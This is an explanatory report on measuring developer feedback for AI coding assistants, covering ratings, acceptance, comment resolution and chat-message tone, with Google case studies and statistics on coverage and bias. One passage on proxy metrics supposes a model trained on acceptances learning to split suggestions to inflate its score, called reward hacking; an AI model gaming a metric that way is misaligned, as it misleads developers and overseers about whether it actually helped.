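# How developers' feedback on AI coding assistants is measured, and how far it can be trusted

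## What the feedback signals are and what they are meant to measure

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes, explains, checks or changes software using a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text and code to generate more of both. Companies that sell or buy these assistants want to know whether they help developers. They can ask developers to rate the output, typically with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or they can log what developers do with the output and draw conclusions from that. Few developers press the buttons, and the same logged action can have several causes, so neither method directly measures whether the assistant helped.

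### Four kinds of assistant

Developers mostly work in an editor or an IDE (integrated development environment), which is an editor with added tools for running, searching and checking code. With inline completion, the assistant sends the surrounding code to a model as the developer types, then displays the model's guess at what comes next in the editor. The guess can be anything from a word to a whole function. Pressing a key, usually Tab, inserts it, and typing on makes it disappear. The developer sees only part of what the model could offer. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) describes how Copilot, the assistant made by the code-hosting company GitHub, chooses when to ask the model, abandons a request when the developer has already moved on, and limits how much of the reply appears on the screen.

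Chat assistants appear in a panel beside the code. The developer asks a question in ordinary language, perhaps pasting in an error message, and gets an explanation, some code or both. The answer may contain no code to insert, and even when it does, someone who asks why a program fails to build can read the explanation and fix the cause by hand without using that code. For this reason, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) argue in *Reading Between the Lines* that counting acceptances works for completion but not for chat.

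Teams that share code rarely let one person change it without others seeing the change. The author submits the change as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that colleagues read before someone merges it into the shared code. These reviewers can leave comments on particular lines. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes the process at Google. The reviewer attaches a comment to a place in one snapshot of a file, and the author edits a local copy and exports a new snapshot for the next round. The code goes in once the author and every reviewer are satisfied and no automatic check blocks it.

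An AI reviewer posts the same kind of comments. On GitHub, Copilot's comments often include a ready-made edit that the author can apply in a few clicks, and people can reply to them or mark the thread (the comment and its replies) as resolved. According to GitHub's instructions, these reviews by default neither approve a pull request nor request changes, so an author can ignore them and merge unless the project has stricter rules.

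Agents take on a whole task, such as adding a feature or fixing a failing test, and edit files in several steps without waiting for approval of each one. The code is often in the files before the developer has looked at it, unlike in what GitHub calls a "suggest then accept" flow. Any feedback comes later, when the developer undoes an edit, gives a new instruction or abandons a pull request. GitHub also puts a thumbs button on the pull requests that its own agent writes.

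### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement the developer gives deliberately, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the company interprets as a judgement, such as pressing Tab to accept a suggestion. A developer who presses Tab wants some code in a file and is probably not trying to rate it.

The distinction comes from web search and recommender systems, where engineers also had few ratings but plenty of logs. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of Cornell students searching with Google and compared their clicks with the ratings of separate judges. When the judges thought the top result better than the second and a student clicked only one of the two, the click went to the top result 19 times out of 20. When the judges preferred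 the second, the top result still got 5 clicks out of 7. The samples were small, but the bias held when the researchers secretly swapped the two results. Students also clicked on worse pages when the whole list was worse, so a click was poor evidence that a page was good. It was better evidence that one page was more relevant than another. When a student skipped one result and clicked a lower one, the judges agreed with the student's choice about 81% of the time, compared with 89.5% agreement among the judges themselves. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) described a similar problem with television. A person who does not watch a programme may dislike it or may never have heard of it, and a viewer may be asleep while it plays. They therefore recorded both a preference, which is 1 if the person watched the programme at all and 0 if not,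 and a confidence in that preference, c = 1 + αr, where r is the number of times the person watched it and α is a constant (40 worked well). The zeros get the lowest confidence because not watching is the weakest evidence.

The signals that companies collect from coding assistants fall under the same two headings.

| Signal | Kind | Event in the log | Judgement people read into it |
|---|---|---|---|
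| Thumbs | Explicit | The developer clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on one output | This output was useful, or it was not |
| Survey answer | Explicit | The developer picks a degree of agreement with a statement about the tool | The tool as a whole helps, or it does not |
| Hover | Implicit | The pointer rests on marked code and the assistant's message opens | The message deserved a look |
| Acceptance | Implicit | The developer inserts, applies or copies code with one of the tool's own controls | The suggestion was worth having |
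| Dismissal | Implicit | The developer rejects a suggestion, types past it, or closes a comment without changing anything | The output was wrong or unwanted |
| Persistence | Implicit | Accepted code is still in the file, unchanged or nearly so, after a set time | The suggestion was right |
| Follow-up message | Mostly implicit | The developer writes to the assistant again after an answer | The answer satisfied, or it failed |
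| Comment resolution | Mostly implicit | Someone closes the thread, or the lines under the comment change before the merge | The author fixed the problem |

What a signal measures depends on the rules for recording it. GitHub's current metrics count code from a chat answer as accepted if the developer copies it with the Copy button, but not if they select it and press Ctrl+C. The suggestion-based counts also exclude edits that an agent writes directly into files. Measures of persistence depend on when the code is checked and how much change is allowed. Ziegler and colleagues checked accepted completions at four points between 30 seconds and ten minutes, and called one "mostly unchanged" if its edit distance from the original (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other) was under 33%.

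Dismissing a suggestion may provide the kind of negative signal that the television data lacked. Companies log these dismissals, and *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) draws on 66,329 records of accepted and rejected suggestions from one industrial partner. But a developer who keeps typing past a suggestion may not have read it, in which case the recorded rejection doesn't reflect an opinion of the suggestion.

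A person or machine needs rules to classify follow-up messages as feedback. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), a method for evaluating models with real coding dialogues, treats a request for clarification as negative if it suggests that the previous answer failed, and thanks as positive only if they clearly refer to the answer's usefulness. The obvious reading can be wrong in context. In one labelled example from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, a user tells the assistant to use a different login method "instead". The message is labelled neutral because the user had never specified a method and the assistant's choice was not wrong. In another, a user asks for a new field "based on this data structure", and the message is labelled positive because it builds on what the assistant supplied. Some messages, such as "that fixed it", are as explicit as a rating button.

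Comment resolution is the most ambiguous signal in the table. One of GitHub's help pages describes comments closed with the "Resolve conversation" button as "dismissed", so the same click can close a comment that the author followed and one that the author thought was wrong. In August, GitHub (2026) added a menu beside the button with three reasons for resolving a Copilot comment: "Addressed", "Won't fix" and "Incorrect". Picking a reason turns an implicit signal into an explicit one, but a comment resolved without a reason is as ambiguous as before.

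Companies turn these events into ratios. The acceptance rate, a common industry measure, is the share of displayed suggestions that developers insert. The resolution rate is the share of review comments that count as dealt with, under whatever rule the measurer has chosen. The "useful ratio" is the share of ratings that are positive, which leaves out unrated outputs.

### Five meanings of "useful"

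A developer who calls an assistant useful may mean that its output was correct, that it was welcome, that it led to some action, that it saved time, or that it improved the finished program. People who write about these tools switch between these meanings, and some measurements mix them.

Developers don't always welcome correct output. Google's automated reviewer correctly flagged missing full stops in code comments, but human reviewers often let these pass, and Vijayvergiya and colleagues conceded that making an author go back to add a full stop may do more harm than good. In chat, Nam and colleagues point out, a developer can be content with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one that is hard to follow.

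A developer may accept a block of code in order to read it properly and then delete it, spending time on both. Deletion does not prove the suggestion was useless, though. Ziegler and colleagues argue that a rough template to tinker with may be as valuable as a flawless but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. If they are right, measuring how much accepted code persists undercounts some of the most helpful suggestions.

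Developers can also like a tool without finishing their tasks sooner. The same paper cites an earlier comparison of Copilot with IntelliCode, Microsoft's older completion tool, which found no measurable effect on task time, although developers' comments were notably positive. Feedback is an even less direct measure of the final code. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing the review thread, and establishing that the problem is gone, which review logs tend to conflate. A useful comment may lead to only a partial fix, and a later change elsewhere in the program can undo a complete fix while the thread is still marked "resolved".

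The confusion affects research as well as marketing. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) count an AI review comment as useful if a human marked its thread as resolved or a developer replied that the issue was fixed. The first criterion would count a comment as useful even if a developer closed it in irritation. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) define helpfulness more broadly, to include comments that prompt discussion among developers, and infer it from developers' replies. Both definitions are defensible, but they measure different things, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

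### What to ask of a signal

How far such a percentage can be trusted depends on how much it covers, who responds, which meaning of "useful" it tracks, and what happens when it becomes a target.

Coverage is the share of an assistant's outputs for which the signal exists. Suppose an AI reviewer posts 1,000 comments and gets eight thumbs up and two thumbs down. Its useful ratio is 80%, but the ratings cover only 1% of its comments. Acceptance has much higher coverage because every suggestion shown either goes into the file or does not. Follow-up messages never cover the last answer in a conversation, and a developer may stop there because the problem is solved or because the assistant is not helping.

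Low coverage is a bigger problem because the outputs that draw feedback may differ from those that draw none. The resulting error is called non-response bias, and it can run in either direction, since people may click mainly when they are annoyed or mainly when they already like the tool. The developers who answered Ziegler and colleagues' survey accepted slightly more of Copilot's suggestions than its users in general. Implicit signals can have the same weakness. Lin and colleagues left out comments that got no reply, so they could have missed comments that developers acted on without replying.

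All eight signals are proxies, measured in place of the quantity that matters. Thumbs and survey answers come closest to measuring whether the developer was pleased, and acceptance and resolution to measuring whether the developer acted. None of the eight measures time saved or faults avoided. To learn about those, a company has to collect evidence from outside the log, such as a timed task, an independent reader's assessment or a test that the code must pass, and check whether the signal correlates with it.

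A proxy that holds up well in observation can still fail once someone tries to raise it. Ziegler and colleagues give an example for acceptance rate, in which each suggestion is split in half and the developer sees the second half only after accepting the first. Suppose developers used to accept 30 suggestions out of 100. After the split, they accept 60 out of 130, because each acceptance now counts as two while the 70 refusals still count once each. The rate rises from 30% to 46%, but the developers end up with the same code and need 30 more keystrokes to get it. In this example an engineer inflates the rate, but a model trained on acceptances could learn to do the same. Researchers call that reward hacking, which means that a model raises its training score without doing what its makers wanted the score to measure.

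## Thumbs ratings, hovering and code changes in Google's AutoCommenter

AutoCommenter is an AI reviewer that checks code for violations of Google's coding guidelines. It is a useful first case because Google collected ratings, hovers and evidence of fixes for the same tool, and also ran a controlled experiment. Vijayvergiya and colleagues describe the results but withhold the absolute numbers of developers and comments for confidentiality.

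### How the system comments on code

Google has formal style guides for 15 programming languages, and some of those languages have hundreds of pages of further advice. Linters, which check code against fixed rules, can enforce a limit on line length but cannot judge whether a code comment is clear or whether an exception to a rule is justified. Human reviewers do that, and they often link to the relevant guideline in their remarks. The AutoCommenter team turned these linked remarks from past reviews into about 800,000 training examples. From these, the model learned to predict where in a source file a reviewer would comment and which guideline the reviewer would link to.

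For each file, the model returns either nothing or one or more locations and links to guidelines, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers see a stock summary of the linked guideline rather than text written by the model, so a thumbs down does not show whether the model chose the wrong guideline, the summary is hard to follow, or the guideline itself seems pointless to the developer.

In the editor, AutoCommenter draws a wavy blue line under the code, and the developer hovers over it to read the comment. In code review, the comment appears next to the code on a coloured background that distinguishes it from human comments. The editor and code review do not show the same comments, because they use different methods. For code review, the system generates four candidate answers per file, which takes a median of two seconds. That is too slow for someone who is typing, so the editor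 uses a faster method that generates only one. In a trial on past reviews, the faster method was more repetitive, with the ten most common guidelines accounting for 80% of its comments, compared with 41% for the slower method.

The system also drops comments on lines the author has not changed, because developers seldom act on those. With the slower method and this filter, the system produced comments in about 3.9% of changed files during the trial.

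### The buttons and the ratios built on them

Code authors and reviewers can rate each AutoCommenter comment in code review with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Reviewers can also click "Please fix" to tell the author, in a new comment, to deal with the problem before merging. The editor has a similar feedback mechanism. For the useful ratio, Vijayvergiya and colleagues count a thumbs up or a "Please fix" as positive and a thumbs down as negative.

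"Please fix" is older than AutoCommenter. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*, describe a Google platform that ran about 30 conventional program checkers on code under review. Reviewers could click "Please fix" on a finding, and either side could click "Not useful". Some findings came with a ready-made edit, which the author could preview and then apply with "Apply fix". The team judged each checker by its not-useful rate:

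not-useful rate = Not useful ÷ (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix)

A checker with a rate of 10% or more went on probation, and its writer had to show progress. Above 25%, the team could switch the checker off at once, though they usually helped the writer fix it. Google's target for releasing AutoCommenter more widely was a useful ratio of 80%, so up to 20% of rated comments could be negative. A 20% rate would have put AutoCommenter on probation under Tricorder's rule, although the two systems' rates are calculated from slightly different clicks.

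The not-useful rate leaves out unrated findings, which fits poorly with Tricorder's own definition of an "effective false positive" as any report that the developer chooses not to act on. By that definition, a finding that a developer reads and ignores counts against the checker. On an average day, reviewers clicked "Please fix" on 716 findings and developers clicked "Not useful" on 48, while the platform produced about 93,000. Most of the 93,000 were on unchanged lines and did not appear in the review. The team could not measure how many findings developers saw, so they could not calculate coverage.

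Reviewers click "Please fix" to make the author do something, so they have a practical reason to click it on good comments. A thumbs down brings them little immediate benefit, which may push the ratio up. Sadowski and colleagues also noticed errors in both directions. Many authors fixed a problem before the reviewer saw it, so good findings got no "Please fix". Developers also ignored findings they did not intend to fix instead of clicking "Not useful", and some clicked that link by accident.

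The code's author may also disagree with a reviewer's click. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2023), in *Please fix this mutant*, studied another tool in Google's review system, for mutation testing. It puts a small artificial fault into the code and runs the tests. If they all pass, it shows the fault to the developers as a gap in their tests. The researchers examined 60 code changes in which a reviewer had clicked "Please fix" but the records showed the gap still open when the code was merged. In 27 of them, the code's author had argued against the request, usually because the extra test did not seem worth writing. AutoCommenter's useful ratio would count such a click as positive.

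### Clicks, hovers and fixes compared

Developers gave explicit feedback on about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments in code review and about 2% of its warnings in the editor. They hovered over about 50% of the editor warnings. The team estimated that authors changed their code to resolve about 40% of comments.

Coverage of 10% is not unusually low for Google. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that developers gave explicit feedback on 66,798 of the 2,110,489 findings the mutation-testing tool showed them, or about 3%. Ratings are also scarcer in Google's chat assistant than in its code review.

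The difference between 10% in review and 2% in the editor has several possible causes. An author and at least one reviewer can rate a review comment, and the reviewer has an extra button. Only one person sees an editor warning, often while the code is still unfinished. The comments also differ, because the editor uses the quicker, more repetitive method. The difference therefore doesn't show that developers valued the review comments more.

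Developers have to hover over an editor warning to read it. If they don't, they probably never learn what it was about, so the lack of a rating doesn't show what they thought of it. It can therefore be better to measure ratings as a share of the warnings that developers hovered over. If nobody rates a warning without hovering over it, the 2% of all warnings that received feedback amount to about 4% of those hovered over.

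But a hover does not show that the developer read the comment, let alone agreed with it. The pointer may have crossed the underline on its way to something else. Even developers who hover deliberately do so before they know what the comment is about, so a useless comment may get as many hovers as a useful one. Evidence of quality would have to come from what the developer did next, such as editing the marked line.

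How often developers look at a suggestion also depends on how it is displayed. Another Google tool suggests edits in response to human review comments. Its team added a prominent "Show ML-edit" button beside each comment, and developers previewed about 40% of the suggestions at launch, according to Google Research's *Resolving code review comments with ML*. A bolder underline might similarly raise AutoCommenter's hover rate even if its comments were no better.

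### How the team arrived at 40%

The estimate for fixes combines a large automatic count with a small manual check.

1. The researchers took 6,000 pairs of snapshots. The first snapshot in each pair was the one on which AutoCommenter posted a comment, and the second was the version that the author eventually merged.
2. Lines move during a review, so a program matched old lines to new ones by the structure of the code.
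3. In 50% of the pairs, the model no longer made the comment on the merged version.
4. An unrelated edit can also make a comment disappear by changing the model's prediction. The researchers therefore read 40 randomly chosen pairs from those in which the comment had gone. In 32 of the 40, or 80%, the author had directly fixed the problem.
5. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40.

The sample of 40 is the main source of statistical uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for 32 out of 40 is about 65% to 90% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. Halving those figures gives a resolution rate between about 33% and 45%. Sampling error in the 6,000 pairs adds only about one percentage point either way.

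The interval does not account for errors in the method. Nobody hand-checked the pairs in which the model repeated its comment, and some of those developers may have fixed the problem anyway, in which case 40% is too low. Alenezi argues that changed lines alone are poor evidence of a fix, so the manual check gives some protection against an estimate that is too high.

A larger difficulty is that the author might have changed the code anyway, because a human reviewer pointed out the problem or for some other reason. Petrović and colleagues call the attribution of a change to one automated finding "fuzzy at best", because several tools can flag the same fault. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) found such overlaps at the Japanese company GA technologies, whose AI reviewer runs several agents on the same code. Of 190 comments from one agent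 that had a recorded code change, 58 were on a line where another agent had commented in the same session, and the other agent's comment also had a recorded change. One edit could therefore count as a success for two comments.

Google could have measured AutoCommenter's own contribution by running the model on some developers' code without showing them the comments, then counting how many of the problems it found were fixed anyway. Vijayvergiya and colleagues report no such comparison.

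Even with these doubts, the estimate shows that the buttons record little of how developers respond. If 10% of comments get feedback and 80% of that is positive, 8% of all comments get a positive click. Code authors fixed the problem in about 40% of comments, so at least four out of five of those comments had no positive click, even if every comment with a positive click was among them.

### What the unrated comments could hide

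The same figures show that the useful ratio is a weak estimate of the share of all comments that are useful. Suppose AutoCommenter posts 1,000 comments and developers rate 100 of them, 80 positively. The true useful share is 8% if none of the other 900 is useful and 98% if all of them are. With coverage c and useful ratio r, the true share lies between cr and cr + (1 − c). Collecting more data at the same coverage and ratio does not narrow this range, which would still be 8% to 98% with a million comments and 100,000 ratings. At the editor's coverage of 2%, the same ratio would give a range of 1.6% to 99.6%.

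Those limits allow for any behaviour by the developers who didn't click, but a more ordinary bias can also make the ratio badly wrong. Suppose half of the 1,000 comments are useful, and developers click on 16% of the useful ones but 4% of the others. That gives 80 positive clicks and 20 negative ones, so coverage is 10% and the useful ratio is 80%. The table compares this case with two others that produce the same clicks.

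| True useful share | Useful comments rated | Other comments rated | Coverage | Useful ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 4% | 10% | 80% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 94% | 8.5% | 34% | 10% | 80% |

The odds that a comment is useful are the useful share divided by the rest. The odds among rated comments equal the true odds multiplied by a/b, where a is the click rate on useful comments and b is the click rate on the others. An observed ratio of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. In the first row, a/b is 4, so the true odds are even. In the last row, annoyed developers click four times as readily as satisfied ones, so a/b is 1/4 and the true odds are 16 to 1. The button data are the same in all three rows, so only outside evidence can show which row applies.

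In their mutation-testing study, Petrović and colleagues traced 2,806 findings to the end of their reviews, including 2,189 that nobody had rated, and checked whether the final tests caught the artificial fault. The tests did so for 56% to 63% of findings marked "Please fix", 12% to 30% of those marked "Not useful", and 31% to 41% of those with no rating, depending on the size of the code change. Developers who gave no rating therefore neither ignored every finding nor agreed with every one.

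A rough calculation suggests that the unrated findings were worse than the rated ones. In the 2021 study of the same tool, 82% of the rated findings were positive. If the unrated findings were equally good, and developers resolved about 60% of good findings and 20% of bad ones whether or not anyone clicked, they would have resolved about 53% of the unrated findings (0.82 × 60% + 0.18 × 20%). The actual figure was 31% to 41%. The comparison is imperfect, because a "Please fix" obliges the author to respond and so raises the resolution rate, but it supports the first row of the table more than the last.

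If a fixed comment counts as a useful one, AutoCommenter's resolution estimate also narrows the range for AutoCommenter, raising the lower limit from 8% to about 40%. Not everyone would accept that rule, since an author may fix a trivial point just to get a change approved.

### Raising the ratio from 54% to 80%

In July 2022, Google gave AutoCommenter to about 3,000 volunteers. After several months, the useful ratio had levelled off at around 54%. In April 2023, the team recruited 15 developers from partner teams to find out why. These raters examined about 370 comments without seeing the original feedback, and considered whether each comment was correct and whether they would have acted on it as the code's author. They judged 60% of the comments useful, compared with 54% for the developers who had clicked.

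The two totals are similar, but they reveal little about agreement on individual comments. With 60% and 54%, the raters and the developers could have agreed on as many as 94% of the comments or as few as 14%. Vijayvergiya and colleagues do not report the actual figure. The whole sample also came from comments that already had feedback, so the study checked whether the clicks were reasonable but provided no information about unrated comments. Having the raters judge a random sample of 370 unrated comments would have taken about as much work, and would have estimated the share they considered useful to within about five percentage points.

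The raters' notes were more informative than the percentages. Some comments linked to a page with several guidelines, and the code's author could not tell which one applied. Some summaries did not explain how the guideline applied to the code. One guideline discourages command-line flags in shared libraries, but some libraries exist to be configured that way, and the model had not learnt the exception. Another guideline recommends one of two functions for adding an item to a C++ list when either would work, but the model also recommended it where only the other function was suitable.

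Some of these comments were correct but unwelcome, so a thumbs down is not a reliable sign of an error. This matters when researchers use ratings as labels, as in *HalluJudge* (2026), which tests ways of detecting AI review comments that do not fit the code. It treats a thumbs up from developers at the software company Atlassian as a sign that a comment fits, and a thumbs down as a sign that it may not. The developers gave a thumbs up to 370 of the 557 comments they rated. If they rated comments as Google's developers did, some of the other 187 were also correct but unwelcome.

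At Google, the raters' answers pointed to 17 guidelines whose comments developers could not usefully act on. Removing those comments from the past data raised the useful ratio from 54% to 66% in the developers' ratings and from 60% to 74% in the raters' own. The team then suppressed five similar guidelines and rewrote the summaries of all the frequently cited ones. After these changes, the ratio reached the 80% target.

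The increase from 54% to 66% probably overstates the gain on new comments, because the team calculated it from the same ratings that helped to identify the bad guidelines. For the figure to rise that much, the 17 guidelines must have accounted for at least 18% of the rated comments, and more if developers liked any of those comments. The later rise to 80% in live use is better evidence, although the team cannot separate the effect of the new summaries from that of suppressing the guidelines.

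Suppression raises the ratio by removing bad comments, without adding good ones. A team could raise it further by letting the system comment only on its safest guidelines, but developers would then get less help. Vijayvergiya and colleagues were aware of this trade-off. They began with a confidence threshold of 0.98 to protect developers' trust, but replaced it with a separate threshold for each guideline after finding that about 80% of the predictions below it were correct. They also checked breadth after release and found that the guidelines AutoCommenter cited covered 68% of past human review comments that had linked to a guideline.

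### The experiment on half of Google's developers

In July 2023, Google switched AutoCommenter on for about half of its developers, chosen at random, and left it off for the rest. The two groups were alike in size, seniority and programming languages. This kind of comparison avoids non-response bias because it includes everyone, whether or not they click anything.

The team found no statistically significant change in how long reviews took, how much time developers actively spent on them, or how many rounds of comment and response they needed. Coding speed improved slightly, and the team guessed that this was because developers interrupted their work less often to look up documentation. They concluded that the tool did no harm and released it to everyone in October.

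AutoCommenter had a useful ratio of 80% but produced no detectable saving in review time. A small saving may still have gone undetected. If AutoCommenter commented in only about 4% of changed files, any benefit would be small when averaged over all reviews, and Vijayvergiya and colleagues do not report how small an effect they could have detected. Even a small percentage saving would matter to Google, whose reviews take up thousands of developer-years every year. The gain in coding speed is also uncertain, since one small improvement among several outcomes may be chance.

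Google has since used the same design to compare models. Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, randomly assigned 29,000 developers to Google's standard Gemini model or to a version trained further on the company's internal code. Over seven working days in September 2025, developers using the specialised model needed 23% fewer rounds of conversation and accepted 4.5% more of its blocks of code. The share of accepted code that survived into the final submission was 16.8% higher. These measures come from logs of developers' actions, so they do not depend on anyone's willingness to rate. They are still proxies, and the size of the advantage depends heavily on which one the company chooses.

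### Finding faulty guidelines with few clicks

Sparse ratings can still be good enough to identify which guidelines need repair. The team only has to know which guidelines do worse than others, so it doesn't need the true share of comments that are useful. Non-response bias distorts that comparison less. If satisfied developers are four times as likely to click as dissatisfied ones for every guideline, all the ratios are too high but their order is correct. The same reasoning applies to comparing one guideline's ratios over time.

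A serious fault can also be detected from only a few ratings. Suppose one guideline has ten ratings, all negative, while the system as a whole has a useful ratio of 54%. If the guideline were no worse than average, the probability of ten negatives in a row would be about 1 in 2,400. If developers rate 10% of comments, ten ratings require about 100 comments. That is a realistic number for one guideline, because 85 guidelines accounted for 90% of AutoCommenter's comments.

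Tricorder and the mutation-testing tool both benefited in this way. In week 24 of 2014, someone introduced a bug into a Tricorder checker for Java documentation, and "Not useful" clicks rose sharply. The checker's developer traced the cause using the click logs and bug reports, and a fix went out in week 33. The mutation-testing team used complaints about particular kinds of artificial fault to write rules that suppressed them, and the positive share of ratings rose from 80% to 89%.

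The argument is weaker when the group of people giving ratings changes. AutoCommenter's early ratings came from volunteers and its later ones from the whole company, so part of any change in its ratio may reflect who was rating. Guidelines can also differ in how often their comments get rated, because developers may click on a comment that irritates them but ignore one that is merely pointless.

Clicks also don't show why developers chose a rating. The AutoCommenter team made its quickest discovery through written reports. Within days of the release to volunteers, developers filed a large number of issues, many about a single guideline on Python imports. The guideline had changed in early 2022, but the training data included older review comments that followed the previous version. The team blocked the outdated comments with a filter, without retraining the model. In Tricorder, an earlier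 system, anyone who clicked "Not useful" saw a link to a pre-filled bug report, and Sadowski and colleagues found that between 10% and 60% of those clicks, depending on the checker, led to a report.

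## Ratings and the tone of follow-up messages in Google's Cider Chat

Cider Chat is the AI assistant in Cider, Google's internal editor. Developers ask it about code, paste in errors and discuss possible solutions. Each answer has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but few developers click them. How often developers accept suggested code is a poor substitute for ratings in chat, because an answer may contain no code to insert.

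Google can also count how many people keep using the assistant, but this shows that a developer was unhappy only weeks later, and doesn't show which answer caused it. Nam and colleagues therefore used the developer's next message to judge the previous answer. Research from the 1990s had found that people apply social habits to computers, so they expected developers to thank or scold an assistant much as they would a colleague. Some did; one wrote "Thanks, that fixed the build error", and another wrote "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!".

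### From a message to a score

1. The researchers set aside the first message in each conversation, because it has no earlier answer to react to. Conversations with only one message drop out altogether.
2. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, puts each remaining message into one of five classes, from extremely negative to extremely positive.
3. Messages that consisted mostly of a pasted error log often came out as negative, although the developer had expressed no annoyance. For every negative message, a second prompt therefore separates the developer's own words from the log, and the model classifies those words alone.
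4. The five classes become scores of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A conversation's score is the average over its scored messages.

The classifier's input includes the text of the message but not the answer before it. A message such as "it also has to handle empty files" may be a correction, but its tone is neutral. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions with AI assistants in editors, uses separate categories for messages that redirect the assistant and messages that express a feeling.

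Removing the logs also removes some evidence of dissatisfaction. Nam and colleagues told human labellers to count an error caused by the assistant's last suggestion as a sign of dissatisfaction. But if the developer pastes only that error, the third step leaves no text to score.

Averaging has odd effects too. A single negative message gives a score of −0.5 if it is the only one scored, but −0.05 if it is averaged with nine neutral messages. Three negative messages followed by an extremely positive thank-you average −0.125, although the developer seems to have got what they needed. Nam and colleagues deliberately chose the simplest method as a first trial.

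### How many messages have a tone

The logs cover 10 March to 11 May 2025, when more than 10,000 people used Cider Chat. The researchers randomly selected 372 of those who had made more than 10 requests. These developers had about 6,300 conversations and sent about 36,000 messages, which the study calls turns. The numbers of neutral, negative and positive messages below are calculated from the rounded percentages.

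| Group | Share of all turns | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| First message, not scored | 17% | 6,300 |
| Neutral message | 75% | 27,000 |
| Negative message | 7% | 2,500 |
| Positive message | 1% | 360 |
| Thumbs up or down, for comparison | 0.6% | 200 |

Tone therefore provided a signal for about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did. The ratings came from about 120 conversations, or 2% of the total. Using tone gives a team many more examples of success and failure to read, though the strongest reactions were still rare. Only about 0.2% of turns (roughly 70 messages) were extremely negative, and 0.03% (roughly 10) were extremely positive.

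The gaps in coverage are systematic. The last answer in every conversation has no follow-up message, and in about 2,100 conversations it is the only answer. The analysis also misses the reaction of a developer who gives up on a conversation and asks again in a new one, because the new request is a first message. The threshold of 10 requests excludes people who tried the assistant a few times and abandoned it, and they may have been the least satisfied.

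### Comparing tone with ratings, human labels and later use

Developers rated about 200 answers, but only 32 of those were followed by a message classified as positive or negative. The other 170 or so were followed by a neutral message or none at all. Even developers who felt strongly enough to rate an answer mostly didn't show their opinion in what they typed, so a neutral message is poor evidence of a neutral opinion.

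In the 32 cases with both signals, tone and thumbs tended to agree. Nam and colleagues used a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the two signals were unrelated, and obtained 7.98 (p < 0.01). This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 (the square root of 7.98/32), a moderate association from a very small sample. If few of the 32 messages were positive, as the overall figures suggest, the test is only approximate.

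Two authors also labelled a random sample of 50 messages from each category, this time reading the surrounding conversation. The automatic label matched the final human label in 75% of cases overall, with 85% agreement for negative messages, 75% for neutral and 69% for positive.

The result for neutral messages matters most because there are so many of them. If a quarter of the 27,000 really expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, the classifier missed almost 7,000 such messages and correctly found about 2,400. The estimate of a quarter comes from a sample of 50, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 38%, but even 15% would mean about 4,000 missed messages. Some of these may have been positive, because the labelling rules count moving smoothly on to the next step as satisfaction, and a developer can do that without praising the assistant.

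The human labels are themselves guesses about what the developer felt. The two labellers agreed well before discussing their differences (Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.72), but they followed the same rules, so their agreement does not show that the labels are right. One rule treats an apology in the assistant's next answer as a sign that the developer was dissatisfied, but the answer may contain an apology even when the developer has not complained.

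Tone also depends on who is writing. *What Characteristics Make ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?* (2025), a study of ChatGPT conversations linked in GitHub issues, found that helpful conversations had a more positive and polite tone than unhelpful ones. Developers' messages in the helpful ones also had fewer misspellings and incomplete sentences. Good answers may put people in a better mood, but people who write politely may also write clearer requests and so get better answers.

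Finally, Nam and colleagues compared each developer's average tone score over four weeks with whether that developer made at least one request in the next four. The correlation was 0.15 (p < 0.01), so tone accounts for about 2% of the variation in who returned (0.15² = 0.0225). That is too little for a product team to predict who will leave, and a developer may stop using the assistant because a project has ended.

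### Why complaints outnumber thanks

Negative follow-up messages in Cider Chat outnumber positive ones by about 7 to 1, which would give a useful ratio of around 12%. The ratio is probably this low because developers who want a better answer have to ask for it, while satisfied developers can just close the panel.

Suppose 100 developers each ask one question. Half get a good answer at once, and the other half get a bad answer, complain, and then get a good one. The assistant has given 150 answers, 100 of them good, but the only follow-up messages in the log are 50 complaints.

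Users appear much more satisfied when feedback is collected in other ways. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 73% to 76% of thumbs ratings for Anthropic's assistant Claude were positive in October and November 2024, though it warns that people who rate are self-selected. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which recorded users' reactions to answers from 20 language models, explicit approval made up 55% to 82% of reactions, depending on the model. Most users then continued the conversation in much the same way whether their reaction was good or bad. The products and tasks differ from Google's, but these results fit the idea that satisfied users often don't show it in their next message.

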